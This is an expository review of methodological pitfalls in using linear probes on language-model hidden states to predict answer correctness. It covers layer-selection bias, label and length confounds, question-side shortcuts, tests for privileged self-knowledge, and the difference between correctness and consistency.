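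*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) reports this test on four models of two to eight billion parameters, which judged whether a given answer to a medical exam question was correct. Probes trained on the true labels had an average AUROC of 0.775, and probes trained on shuffled labels averaged 0.488. This comparison slightly overstates the difference, because the first figure uses the best layer of each model and the second averages over all layers.

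Researchers often try probes at dozens of layers, and picking the best one inflates the score. On pure noise, a probe at any one layer is as likely to score below 0.5 as above it, but the best of 29 scores will nearly always be above. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, measured this effect with 45 pairs of sentences, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". Vicidomini swapped the true and false labels at random within pairs, repeated the whole search over layers and recorded the best score. Over 200 repetitions, the best score averaged 0.588, and one in twenty exceeded 0.664. The real labels gave 0.938, which luck can't explain, but a best score of 0.65 from the same design would be weak evidence.

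The remedy is to choose the layer without looking at the test questions. In nested cross-validation, researchers set aside one part of the data, choose the layer by splitting the remainder again, and then test the probe on the part they set aside. Mishra's group found that the rule for choosing the layer doubled the measured loss when probes trained on textbook prose were tested on other styles of writing, such as clinical notes. The average loss of AUROC was 0.080 when they chose each model's layer for its performance across all the styles, and 0.160 when they chose it on textbook prose alone. The bias can also be negligible. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), nested cross-validation changed the scores by at most 0.010, and random labels gave a score of 0.500.

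Related questions can leak information between training and test sets. A probe trained on one sentence of a pair about the Sun may recognise the topic when tested on the other, so Vicidomini always keeps both sentences in the same set. Mishra and colleagues first tested their probes on rewritten questions, including rewrites of the training questions, and the loss from a change of style appeared to be 0.053. The loss was 0.095 on questions that had not appeared in training in any form.

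The same grouping affects how certain a result looks. Researchers often estimate uncertainty with a bootstrap, which recalculates the score on many random resamples of the data. The medical test set had 200 items, a right and a wrong answer to each of 100 questions. Resampling the items separately would make the score look more precise than it is, so Mishra's group resampled whole questions.

### Controls that keep some structure

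Shuffling the labels destroys any relation between labels and text, so we can't use it to identify which relation the probe has found. Hewitt and Liang proposed a stricter comparison in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They studied probes that read a word's part of speech (noun, verb and so on) from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they assigned each word a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared. These tags played no part in ELMo's training, so a probe can only memorise which word has which tag.

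A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones. A small neural network scored about the same on the real tags, at 97.3%, but it got 92.8% of the random ones. The network's high score on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo, because it could have reached nearly the same score by memorising. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's scores on real and random tags its selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network.

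A correctness probe can take a similar shortcut when some groups of hidden states have higher success rates than others. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) examines probes on states from different positions in a text. Success rates vary by position, so a probe could score well just by identifying the position. The control shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but randomizes which questions are labelled as successes. The real probes' AUROC exceeded this control's by an average of 0.284 on a Llama model and 0.263 on a Qwen model, so they were using more than position.

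Accuracy on a control task can depend on the model as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated a control task on a model with random weights and found that accuracy dropped substantially. Differences in selectivity between two models may therefore partly reflect how easily a probe can identify words in each.

A score that beats shuffled labels is not always meaningful either. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), probes at two layers scored above the range that shuffled labels produced, but within the range that randomly chosen directions in the hidden states produced. This can happen if two sets of texts differ in a broad way, such as phrasing, that shifts the hidden states along many directions. Almost any direction will then separate the two sets, even one unrelated to truth.

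### Faulty labels and the length of the answer

Wrong labels can create an apparent signal as well as weaken a real one. Many studies mark an answer as correct if it shares enough words with a reference answer, as measured by a score called ROUGE. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared these labels with verdicts from a language model judge, which agreed much better with human annotators. On one set of questions, a confidence score based on Mistral-7B's token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.852 with the word-overlap labels but only 0.584 with the judge's.

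The likely cause is answer length. Answers of more than 100 tokens consistently failed the word-overlap test, even when they were right. Many confidence scores also depend on length, and this shared dependence makes the score and the label agree. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) describes the same problem and finds that it can make a method look either better or worse than it is. In *The Illusion of Progress*, just repeating the sentences of an answer raised one AUROC from 0.852 to 0.964.

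Length can be informative even when the labels are good, because wrong answers tend to be longer. With the judge's labels, the length of a single answer had an AUROC of 0.67 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.69 for Mistral-7B. The average length over several sampled answers reached 0.72 and 0.71. EigenScore, a method that uses hidden states from several samples, reached 0.75 and 0.69. But *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* found that length ranked last among the methods once a language model judged the answers. Length is not always a strong baseline, but it is very easy to check.

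When an exact answer key is impossible, researchers can at least make the judging stricter. In *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, Liu, Tang and Tung (2026) had a judge model grade each answer using three different prompts and kept only the answers that received the same verdict all three times. Humans who rechecked 100 of these labels agreed with 98% of them. Discarding the disputed answers may also have made the remaining ones easier to separate into correct and incorrect.

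### When the wording gives the answer away

Some datasets supply a right answer and a wrong one, and researchers record the model's hidden states as it reads them instead of having it write its own. If the two kinds of answer differ in style, a probe can separate them without detecting how the model judges the facts. On HaluEval, a widely used dataset of this kind, Hussain and Kantarcioglu got an AUROC of 0.98 from a word-similarity measure that uses no language model. One of their probes scored 0.96 on the supplied answers, but 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers on the same dataset.

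Some such probes may detect more than style. On HaluBench, where the answers are freely generated, two probes reached 0.91 on Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 0.77 for the text measure. The same probes were at chance on RAGTruth, which tests whether answers are faithful to documents in the prompt.

A leak can also come from a single word. Suppose a probe reads the hidden state of the last word, which is "star" in the true sentence and "planet" in the false one. The probe may only be distinguishing the two words. In Vicidomini's tests, this arrangement gave an average AUROC of 0.534 at the input to the first layer, before the model had computed anything. Ending both sentences with a full stop and reading the hidden state there removed the leak.

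Format can be an even stronger clue. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), probes seemed to distinguish types of reasoning perfectly, but each type came from tasks with its own format, and the format alone was enough to separate them perfectly. The paper recommends removing the effect of format from the hidden states, as other studies do with prompt length, then retraining the probe.

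### A model that answers YES to everything

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, removed the clues in the answer's wording by limiting the answer to one word, YES or NO. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, a numbered list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. The 600 valid conclusions came from 30 patterns of logical proof, each written in 20 subject areas. A language model then made an invalid version of each conclusion by changing one element of its meaning, usually by reversing a claim. The labels are exact because they follow from how the researchers built the examples.

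The model answered YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. It also answered YES to another 503 invalid conclusions, which fixed rules had generated without a language model. Listing the options in the other order made no difference.

Yet a linear probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. The researchers trained the probe on 29 of the 30 proof patterns, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every pattern. Nested cross-validation selected layer 18 every time. Resampling whole patterns gave a 95% interval of 0.950 to 0.976, and shuffling labels within patterns almost never produced a comparable score. These checks make chance a very poor explanation.

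Visible text explains more of the result, though not all of it. Word overlap between conclusion and premises gave an AUROC of 0.759, and a text encoder (a separate model that converts passages into numbers) gave 0.642. But the probe still reached 0.897 among the 73 invalid conclusions with essentially the same words as the valid ones. It also did poorly in the first few layers (at most 0.60 up to layer 4), where the surface wording should be easiest to read.

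But a conclusion can sound wrong even to somebody who hasn't seen the premises. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from the prompt, a probe still scored 0.817, compared with 0.962 for the matching probe with the premises in place. Without the premises, the probe scored 0.933 on negated conclusions but only 0.592 on conclusions that swapped the roles of two things, where the probe with the premises scored 0.915. Negated conclusions make up 527 of the 600 invalid conclusions in the main test, so how plausible the sentence sounds probably accounts for a good part of the 0.964 score. The results on role swaps are better evidence that the model had related the conclusion to its premises.

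### One misplaced threshold

If the choice is only between YES and NO, the model answers YES whenever its output score for YES is higher than its score for NO. Villuri's group ranked the conclusions by the YES score minus the NO score and got an AUROC of 0.887, with no probe and no training. This difference tended to be higher for valid conclusions, but that had no effect on the answers because the difference was positive for all 1,200 conclusions. Its average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

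The researchers improved accuracy by moving the threshold. They fitted it on 29 proof patterns and applied it to the thirtieth, counting the model's answer as YES only if the difference exceeded about 2.93. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81.0%. Setting the threshold at the median difference worked equally well and required knowing only that half the conclusions were valid. Neither method changed the ranking of the conclusions, so the AUROC stayed at 0.887.

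Worked examples in the prompt had much the same effect. Four examples moved the average difference almost exactly to zero and raised accuracy to about 81%, while the AUROC hardly changed (0.880 without examples and 0.893 with them). The researchers also varied the wording of the question, the answer words and the order of the options in five models. Across 90 combinations, accuracy fell steadily as the average difference moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93), while the AUROC varied much less.

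In larger models, the output scores contain almost all the information the probe detects. For the four- and eight-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, the YES-minus-NO difference had AUROCs of 0.979 and 0.980, and the probe reached 0.989 on both. Similarly, on medical questions, Mishra and colleagues' probes beat the models' own probability of "Yes" by 0.04 to 0.05 on the two smaller models, but by 0.01 or less on the two larger ones. A probe that predicts correctness may therefore be using information already available in the output, so any claim of hidden knowledge needs the output score as a baseline.

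### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues use the two measurements to diagnose why a model's answers carry no information:

- The verdict is miscalibrated if the YES-minus-NO difference ranks conclusions well but the threshold is in the wrong place. A single correction or a few examples should repair the answers.
- The verdict is concealed if a probe ranks conclusions well but the difference is near chance. Moving the threshold won't help, and only access to the hidden states will.
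- The verdict is absent if both are near chance, which leaves nothing to recover.

By this test, the failure on logic is mostly miscalibration. The probe outperformed the output difference by 0.076 (interval 0.057 to 0.096), so it also detected a small part of the verdict that the output difference did not show.

They built a second task in which the conclusion alone doesn't reveal whether it is correct. An ant starts at the centre of a grid and follows moves such as "3 units left", and the model has to classify a stated final position as correct or incorrect. Every wrong position is the correct endpoint of some other sequence of moves, so right and wrong positions are equally common and look alike. Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. The table gives the AUROC of each measurement.

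| Task for Qwen3-0.6B | Probe, conclusion only | YES-minus-NO difference | Probe, full question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.817 | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Maze, 2–3 moves | 0.500 | 0.587 | 0.704 |
| Maze, 4–6 moves | 0.500 | 0.538 | 0.581 |

On the longer paths, the probe found almost no signal, even with 1,600 examples. This is reassuring, because a strong signal there would have cast doubt on the procedure. On the shorter paths, the probe did clearly better than the output difference, which suggests that the model had computed part of the answer. It might, for example, have computed only that the ant ends up to the left of its starting point.

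The word "absent" is slightly too strong, since a linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form. The scheme also leaves out a failure the researchers found. When they replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, the four-billion-parameter model sometimes ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards, with an AUROC of 0.03. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because the verdict reached the output with the wrong sign.

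### From checking a conclusion to judging one's own answer

The logic experiment is good evidence that hidden states can encode whether a conclusion is valid even when the model's answer doesn't reflect it. But the model didn't write those conclusions. Because Qwen3-0.6B always answers YES, its answer is right exactly when the conclusion is valid, so the same probe also predicts the model's accuracy, with an AUROC of 0.964. It does this by detecting whether the conclusion looks valid, which is the question the model was asked, and need not detect anything about how reliable the model's own processing is. Hidden states from Phi-3.5-mini, a different company's model, predict the same thing with an AUROC of 0.990. The medical study has the same limitation, since exam writers composed its wrong answers.

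The four-billion-parameter model's errors come closer to supporting the hypothesis. It got 82 of the 1,200 conclusions wrong, and a probe trained on other proof patterns gave the correct verdict on 63.4% of those. The model's hidden states may therefore have held evidence against the answers it gave. However, 82 cases is a small sample, and any second method that makes somewhat different mistakes will correct some of the first one's errors.

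Villuri's group also had models write their own conclusions, which is closer to ordinary use. The probes showed no advantage over the visible text in this test. The researchers built a baseline from ten features of the answer, covering its length, format and completeness. With labels based on keywords, the baseline reached an AUROC of 0.870 and the probes 0.856. With stricter labels from two judge models, the baseline scored 0.947 and the probe 0.818 for the four-billion-parameter model. Combining the two added nothing, because these models often failed by writing fragments or half a conclusion, which is obvious from the text.

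The keyword labels marked 15.7% of the answers as correct, compared with 5.5% under the strict standard. Because these labels depended partly on surface features, a probe could predict the labels without detecting correctness. This false signal carried over to proof patterns outside the training set.

A wrong answer to a hard mathematics problem can look as complete as a right one. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested a hidden-state probe on such problems, using Qwen3 models with four and eight billion parameters. Their baseline used eleven features of the written reasoning, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked. It reached an AUROC of 0.78 on the smaller model and 0.77 on the larger, while the probe reached 0.81 on both. The researchers had decided in advance to count only an advantage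 of at least 0.05, so the probe fell short. But the difference was larger than chance would explain, and adding the probe's score to the text features improved the prediction. A simple linear model using the same eleven features did worse than the baseline, so comparing the probe only with that model would have made its advantage look larger.

When a probe combines surface features of the text with hidden states, the surface features can get too little weight to affect the result. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* combined a few surface features with 24,576 hidden-state values in one probe, and the surface features received about 0.01% of the weight. The probe performed just like one without them, which could easily have been mistaken for proof that the text adds nothing. Compressing the hidden states before adding the surface features avoids this problem.

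The strongest evidence for a signal beyond the answer's wording comes from testing detectors on kinds of questions they weren't trained on. Liu and colleagues trained text classifiers and a detector based on internal signals on multi-step questions, then tested them on three sets of simpler questions. On the original kind of question, the text classifiers came within a few points of the internal detector. On the hardest of the new sets, they fell far behind, apparently because they had learned associations that held only in the training data. Without any documents in the prompt, the internal detector scored 0.839 on the original questions and between 0.814 and 0.924 on the new ones. A probe that reads the hidden states before the model starts to answer can't use the answer's wording, though it can still use the question's.

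## Whether the signal is about the model or about the question

Hidden states at the end of a question encode its topic, its form and probably how obscure its subject is. All of these correlate with whether a model answers correctly, so a probe could predict many of the model's errors from features of the question alone.

### A probe that detects only the topic

Suppose a model answers 500 questions about geography and 500 about chess. It gets 90% of the geography questions right and 40% of the chess questions. A probe on its hidden states detects only the topic, so it gives every geography question one score and every chess question a lower one.

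The model has 650 right answers and 350 wrong ones, which makes 227,500 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. In 135,000 of these, the right answer is about geography and the wrong one about chess, so the probe ranks them correctly. It ranks 10,000 pairs the wrong way round. The other 82,500 pairs share a topic, so they tie, and each counts as half a correct pair. The AUROC is (135,000 + 41,250) / 227,500, or 0.775, which is as high as that of many published probes. Within either topic, every question has the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5.

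Topic alone could produce good calibration. A model that assigned 90% confidence to its geography answers and 40% to its chess answers would be perfectly calibrated, with a resolution of 0.0625, about six times that of the two-group example in the first section. So weak calibration by itself is poor evidence that a model monitors its own processing.

The probe has learned something about this particular model, since another model might be better at chess. But it learned this from the labels, which record how the model did on earlier questions. The hidden states supplied only the topic, so anyone with the same record who could tell chess from geography would predict the errors equally well.

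The hypothesis holds only if a model's hidden states contain privileged information, meaning information about the model's correctness that is not in the question or in another model's hidden states. A model computes its hidden states from the text and its weights alone, so anyone with the weights could recompute them. Only information that comes from the weights can be privileged, such as whether the model has stored a particular fact.

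In some tests of self-knowledge, privileged information about the model itself cannot help. The SelfAware dataset asks models to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, such as "Do you like to go to the mountains?" Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) point out in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* that the correct label is the same for every model. Probes for difficulty have a similar problem. In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, probes on four models ranked problems almost identically, with rank correlations of at least 0.926, and surface features of the problems explained about half the variation in probe readings.

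### How well an outsider can predict a model's errors

Seo and colleagues trained a classifier to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly. They encoded each question with sBERT, a text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters, which is small enough that it stores few facts and has no access to Llama. The classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 across six datasets.

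They trace this to several shortcuts. Llama is much better in some subject areas than in others. Questions that offer two choices are easier to get right by guessing. Some answer keys are also incomplete. For example, if the key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, other correct answers count as errors. A classifier can learn which kinds of question have incomplete keys.

ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, is a real case like the geography and chess example, because Llama gets nearly everything right in some subject areas and nearly everything wrong in others. Seo and colleagues first tested on the usual split of the data, then on a split with test questions from subject areas missing from the training set.

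| Predicting Llama-3-8B's errors on ParaRel (AUROC) | Usual split | New subject areas |
|---|---|---|
| Text encoder, question only | 0.826 | 0.576 |
| Probe on Llama's hidden states | 0.888 | 0.703 |
| Llama's token probabilities for a one-word answer | 0.692 | 0.731 |

The probe lost much of its performance on new subject areas, but its lead over the text encoder roughly doubled, from 0.06 to 0.13. The token-probability score was the weakest of the three on the usual split but the strongest on the new areas. Because this score is a single number, it can carry little information about a question's topic and is less likely to depend on topic as a shortcut.

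A lead of 0.13 over sBERT doesn't necessarily come from privileged information. sBERT is a tiny encoder that contains little information about which people and places are obscure, whereas another large language model would contain a good deal. A fair test therefore needs an external model about as capable as the one being tested.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, ran that test and made the strongest case against privileged information. They fine-tuned Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict, from the question alone, whether each model would answer correctly on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. If Llama had privileged information about its own success, it should have predicted that success better than Qwen did. Llama's predictions of its own success were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen's predictions of Llama's success were right 78.2%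 of the time.

Xiao and colleagues also found that a correctness predictor improves when it is trained on records from more models. They trained Qwen3-8B on questions, answers and results from eight models, including itself. This version predicted Qwen3-8B's correctness with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a version trained only on Qwen3-8B's own record. It also predicted the correctness of Phi-3-mini, which was not in its training data, better than a predictor trained specifically on Phi-3-mini (0.876 against 0.853). They conclude that a model can learn reliable confidence from records of past success, whichever models produced them, and doesn't need introspection.

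The comparison between 77.6% and 78.2% is weaker evidence than it seems, because Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly and always predicting "right" would therefore do about as well as either. The AUROCs for the same experiment are more informative.

| Predictor, seeing only the question (AUROC) | Llama3-70B's success | Qwen2.5-72B's success |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.732 |
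| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.753 | 0.763 |

Qwen is the better predictor of both models, so looking at one column can mislead. Averaging over the two models removes this difference in skill. Self-prediction then averages 0.755 and prediction of the other model 0.743, an advantage of about 0.013. The same calculation for two pairs of smaller models in the study gives advantages of 0.009 and 0.005. All three are positive, but with roughly 3,500 test questions they could easily be noise. The study does rule out a large private signal that fine-tuning can bring out on these questions.

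When the predictors also saw the answer, Qwen's lead in predicting Llama's correctness grew to 0.875 against 0.788. Qwen gets more of the questions right, and a model that can answer a question correctly can also check another model's answer to it. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (Gupta and Buscaldi, 2026) has a similar limitation. It found that another model's hidden states could locate the point where a model starts to invent things at least as well as the generating model's own, even when the observer was the smaller model. But the observer could read the generated text, so the result is only weak evidence of what the generating model's hidden states contained before it wrote.

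### Testing only where models disagree

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, accept that outsiders usually do equally well, but argue that this doesn't show privileged information is absent. They had Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B each answer questions from three factual datasets (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two mathematical ones (MATH and GSM1K). For each model, they trained linear probes to predict its correctness from hidden states at the last token of the question. A self-probe reads the model's own hidden states, while an other-model probe reads those of another model given the same question. They probed every fifth layer and averaged the scores.

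On the full test sets, self-probes had no general advantage. In an analysis that also included the larger Qwen3-32B, Gemma's self-probes led the best other-model probe by about 0.02 on factual questions, while the differences for Llama and Qwen2.5-7B were between −0.012 and +0.002. Gemma's hidden states were also usually the best for predicting the other two models, so Gemma's lead may only mean that its hidden states represent questions better. In mathematics, self-probes had no advantage for any model.

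The models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions, which weakens this comparison. Both were right or both were wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. A probe on model B's hidden states that perfectly predicted whether B would be right, and nothing else, would also predict model A's result on about 80% of the factual questions. So the two probes can perform equally well even if both models have privileged information about themselves.

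Ashuach's group therefore tested the probes only on questions where one of the two models was right and the other wrong. On TriviaQA, for example, Gemma and Llama disagreed in this way on 1,588 of 10,000 questions. The group still trained the probes on all kinds of questions. Retraining them on the disagreements would have invalidated the test, because on those questions one model is right exactly when the other is wrong. A probe on one model's hidden states could learn to predict that model's success and reverse the prediction, and would then seem to have information about the other model.

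On the disagreements, self-probes beat the best other-model probe in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, and every difference was statistically significant. Small neural networks used as probes gave the same result. In mathematics, the other-model probes matched or beat the self-probes. When Qwen3-32B was added as another model to probe, self-probes still did better in all nine factual combinations, though two of the three differences on Mintaka were no longer significant.

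### What an advantage of 5% means

Ashuach and colleagues put the factual advantage at about 5%. This appears to be the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the self-probe covers:

(self-probe AUROC − best other-model AUROC) / (1 − best other-model AUROC)

A 5% advantage means that the self-probe closes 5% of the remaining distance to a perfect AUROC, not that it is right on 5% more questions. In the analysis with Qwen3-32B, the raw advantages for the three original models were between 0.015 and 0.034 AUROC. The largest, for Gemma on TriviaQA, was 6.8% of the remaining distance, so the best other-model probe must have scored about 0.50 and the self-probe about 0.53. The same calculation for all nine combinations puts the other-model probes between 0.48 and 0.56 and the self-probes between 0.50 and 0.57. Choosing the best layer for each probe raises the advantage to as much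 as 0.081, but the self-probes still reach only about 0.59.

Low scores are expected on questions that exactly one of the two models answers correctly. Both models tend to fail questions that are hard for everyone, so general difficulty does little to predict which one will succeed. But the low scores also mean that, apart from shared difficulty, a linear probe can read very little before the model answers. Kadavath and colleagues found a similarly small gap between two models' confidence in 2022.

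The test is also biased toward self-probes. When trained on all the questions, a probe on B's hidden states learns to treat signs of B's success as signs of A's success, which is always wrong on the disagreements. A probe that detected B's success perfectly would have an AUROC of 0 there, while a self-probe with random scores would get 0.5. Some of the self-probes' advantage may therefore come from B's privileged information about its own success rather than from A's. However, the advantage appears for all three models, which is hard to explain unless at least some of them carry information about their own success.

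Ashuach and colleagues also consider the objection that disagreements are just unusual questions near the limit of what the models know. They reply that this should hurt all probes equally, but other-model probes lost much more performance than self-probes. The reversal just described would also make other-model probes lose more, so the larger loss doesn't establish how much of the self-probes' advantage is specific to the target model. Most self-probes do seem to beat 0.5 on the disagreements by a few hundredths, which is clearer evidence that some of it is.

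The advantage was near zero in the early layers, became reliably positive starting around layers 10 to 15, and grew with depth. Early layers mostly represent the question's wording, which is the same for every model. Models retrieve facts about the subject of a question in later layers, so a signal that depends on whether this model has stored the fact should appear there. This pattern fits the idea that the probe detects how well memory retrieval went, although early and late layers also differ in many other ways.

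Another experiment suggests that familiarity with the subject matters a lot. The group reduced each question to a list of its names and nouns, preceded by "This text discusses". Probes on the model's hidden states for these lists kept 54% to 75% of their above-chance performance on the factual datasets. Familiarity could be public, because some people and places are famous, or private, because this particular model learned more about them. The experiment can't distinguish the two because it used only each model's own hidden states.

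Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of a mathematics problem lies in its structure, which any model can detect. The timing of the probe may also matter. The models had at most 32 tokens for a factual answer but up to 2,048 for a mathematical one, so a probe applied at the end of the question comes just before the factual answer but long before the mathematical one. A private signal could develop later, during the reasoning.

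### How much hidden states add to features of the prompt

Comparing two models' hidden states requires access to both. A simpler control is to train a classifier on visible features of the prompt and measure how much more accurate the probe is. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, built four such baselines from the words in the question, numerical features such as its length and any year it mentions, its subject area, and a label for how obscure or recent the fact is. The probe's margin is its accuracy minus that of the strongest baseline.

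The questions included 153 obscure ones whose answers were probably in the training data but which the models were expected to miss. Without these, a probe could do well just by separating old, famous facts from events after training ended. For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe's margin in predicting correct answers was 2.4 percentage points on all 784 questions, 3.0 on questions about facts from before training ended, and −2.5 on the obscure ones, all within the variation between test splits. But the same model's hidden states predicted whether it would refuse a question or answer it wrongly 7.4 points better than the prompt features did. Refusing is the model's own behavior, and the last layers have to encode a refusal to produce its first word.

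On two larger sets of trivia questions, PopQA and TriviaQA, Llama 3.2 3B's probe beat the prompt features by 24.9 and 21.3 points when successes and failures were equal in number. The margins for Qwen3-1.7B were 4.4 and 9.6 points. Model size doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen3-4B is larger than the Llama model and its margin on PopQA was only 5.8 points.

Kazei checked whether Llama's probe was mainly detecting refusals, which count as failures and made up 62.9% of Llama's PopQA responses. Excluding refusals left margins of 20.8 and 17.7 points. Kazei also applied probes trained on one dataset to the others without refitting. Llama's probes kept 81% of their advantage over always guessing the more common outcome, and they should not transfer this well if they relied on topics peculiar to one dataset. The probes for Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B kept none of their advantage.

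This is better evidence of a signal beyond the wording than any result for the Qwen model, but Kazei says the baseline is probably a lower limit on what text can predict. A classifier trained on a few hundred questions can't learn how famous a name is unless the name appears in its training data. Llama's hidden states may encode fame, but another model's might encode it equally well. Kazei compared Llama's probe only with prompt features, so the probe's margin over them is an upper estimate of privileged information.

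Hidden states can add less when the baseline already uses more information. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, combined the prompt, the answer text, token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers into one predictor. On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, adding Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states raised the predictor's AUROC by 0.039 (interval 0.026 to 0.052). When the model had to recall catalogue identifiers for software weaknesses and attack techniques, the gain was only 0.004.

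We can learn little from the smaller gain, because the task was to detect identifiers that don't exist, and for another model the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.983, which left almost no room for improvement. The baseline of Li and colleagues also includes the model's own token probabilities, which an outsider reading the question wouldn't have. If the model's private information had already affected those probabilities, it would count toward the baseline. Their gain therefore measures what hidden states add to the output, which may be less than all of the model's private information.

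### Comparing two attempts at the same question

Researchers can remove the question's influence completely by comparing a right and a wrong attempt at the same question. Topic, wording, fame and difficulty are then identical, so a probe that detects only these scores 50%. Researchers can't run this test before the model starts answering, because the hidden state at the end of the question is the same for every attempt. The hidden states diverge only once the sampled tokens differ, and from then on the visible text differs too.

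*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* ran this test on 1,164 logic questions. The probe read the first 48 tokens of reasoning, using only attempts that had not yet stated an answer. Across different questions, using hidden states raised AUROC slightly, from 0.681 to 0.734, but the interval for the gain (−0.006 to 0.109) just includes zero.

The result was clearer when comparing attempts at the same question. In 73 pairs of right and wrong attempts, from questions held out of training, the probe scored the right attempt higher 74% of the time, with an interval of 64% to 83%. Token probabilities and question features did so 52% of the time. Something in those first 48 tokens therefore correlates with success even when difficulty is constant.

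However, a simple text classifier that used only word frequencies in the prompt and the same 48 tokens did as well, picking the right attempt in 75% of the pairs. A fine-tuned language model given the same text reached 72%. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that the hidden states held private information, though it doesn't rule it out.

Both readers may have been detecting how early each attempt stated its answer. In 78% of the 237 pairs from the second set of questions, the right attempt stated its answer later than the wrong one. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the rest. This analysis was done after the main result, so the explanation is a hypothesis that still needs testing.

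The result also has not yet carried over to other settings. On a sister version of the model, the probe scored the right attempt higher in 57% of 102 pairs, and on GSM8K in 53% of 253 pairs. Both intervals include chance. Holding the question constant also does not show which property of an attempt the probe detects. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, found that such signals often match the model's own verdict on an answer when that verdict is wrong.

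## Whether the signal tracks being right or being consistent

Suppose a model answers "Chicago" every time it is asked where Barack Obama was born, and answers "yes" when asked afterwards whether that is correct. Obama was born in Honolulu. A signal that measures how strongly the model favors one answer will be high, and so will a signal that predicts whether the model will later judge its answer correct, but a signal that tracks actual correctness will be low.

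Three properties of an answer are easy to confuse here:

- **Correctness** is agreement with the facts, as recorded in an answer key outside the model.
- **Output consistency** is how concentrated the model's answers to a question are, whether or not they are right.
- **Self-judgement** is the model's own verdict, when asked afterwards, on whether its answer is correct.

An answer's correctness, its consistency and the model's endorsement of it usually coincide, because a competent model mostly repeats right answers and endorses them. A probe that predicts correctness on an ordinary set of questions could therefore be detecting any of the three. To find out which, researchers need cases where the three do not coincide, such as the Chicago answer.

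### Training models to predict their own accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, measured correctness and consistency separately. They used multiple-choice questions that a model answers with a single letter and no reasoning, so both quantities follow from the probabilities it gives to the options. Its accuracy on a question is the probability it gives to the correct option. Its output consistency is:

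consistency = 1 − H(p) / log M

Here M is the number of options, p is the model's probability distribution over them, and H(p) is the entropy of that distribution, the same measure of spread used for sampled answers. Consistency is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. If a model puts 97% on one of four options and 1% on each of the others, its consistency is 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favored option is right, but 0.01 if one of the others is.

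The group used ten small open models, both base and post-trained. The questions came from MMLU-Pro (academic subjects), MedMCQA (medical exams), and a set of arithmetic problems the group generated. They trained each model, together with a linear probe on its last layer, to predict its own accuracy before answering. This training changes the model as well as the probe, so it can create signals that the original model did not have. The test questions came from topics missing from the training data, such as ophthalmology and physiology in the medical set.

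Before training, the models stated their chance of success as a percentage, and these percentages had an average correlation of 0.04 with accuracy. After training, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.73. The improvement is hard to interpret because the two figures come from different methods. An untrained probe gives arbitrary numbers, so no like-for-like baseline exists. The prompt for the percentages also contained no examples and left out the chat format used in post-training, which may have made them worse.

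What the trained confidence follows is more informative than how much it improved. The table gives the correlations for one model, Qwen3.5-9B.

| Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence on held-out topics | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |

On the medical questions, confidence plotted against accuracy forms a U. Confidence is high where the model reliably picks the right option, and also on many questions where it reliably picks a wrong one. Confidence never falls below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, although the model's actual accuracy is often near zero. The Chicago answer would be at the low-accuracy end of the U, with high confidence.

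Even so, a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy is high. The two medical figures together imply that accuracy and consistency correlate with each other at 0.5 or higher on these questions, so a signal that tracks one will predict the other fairly well.

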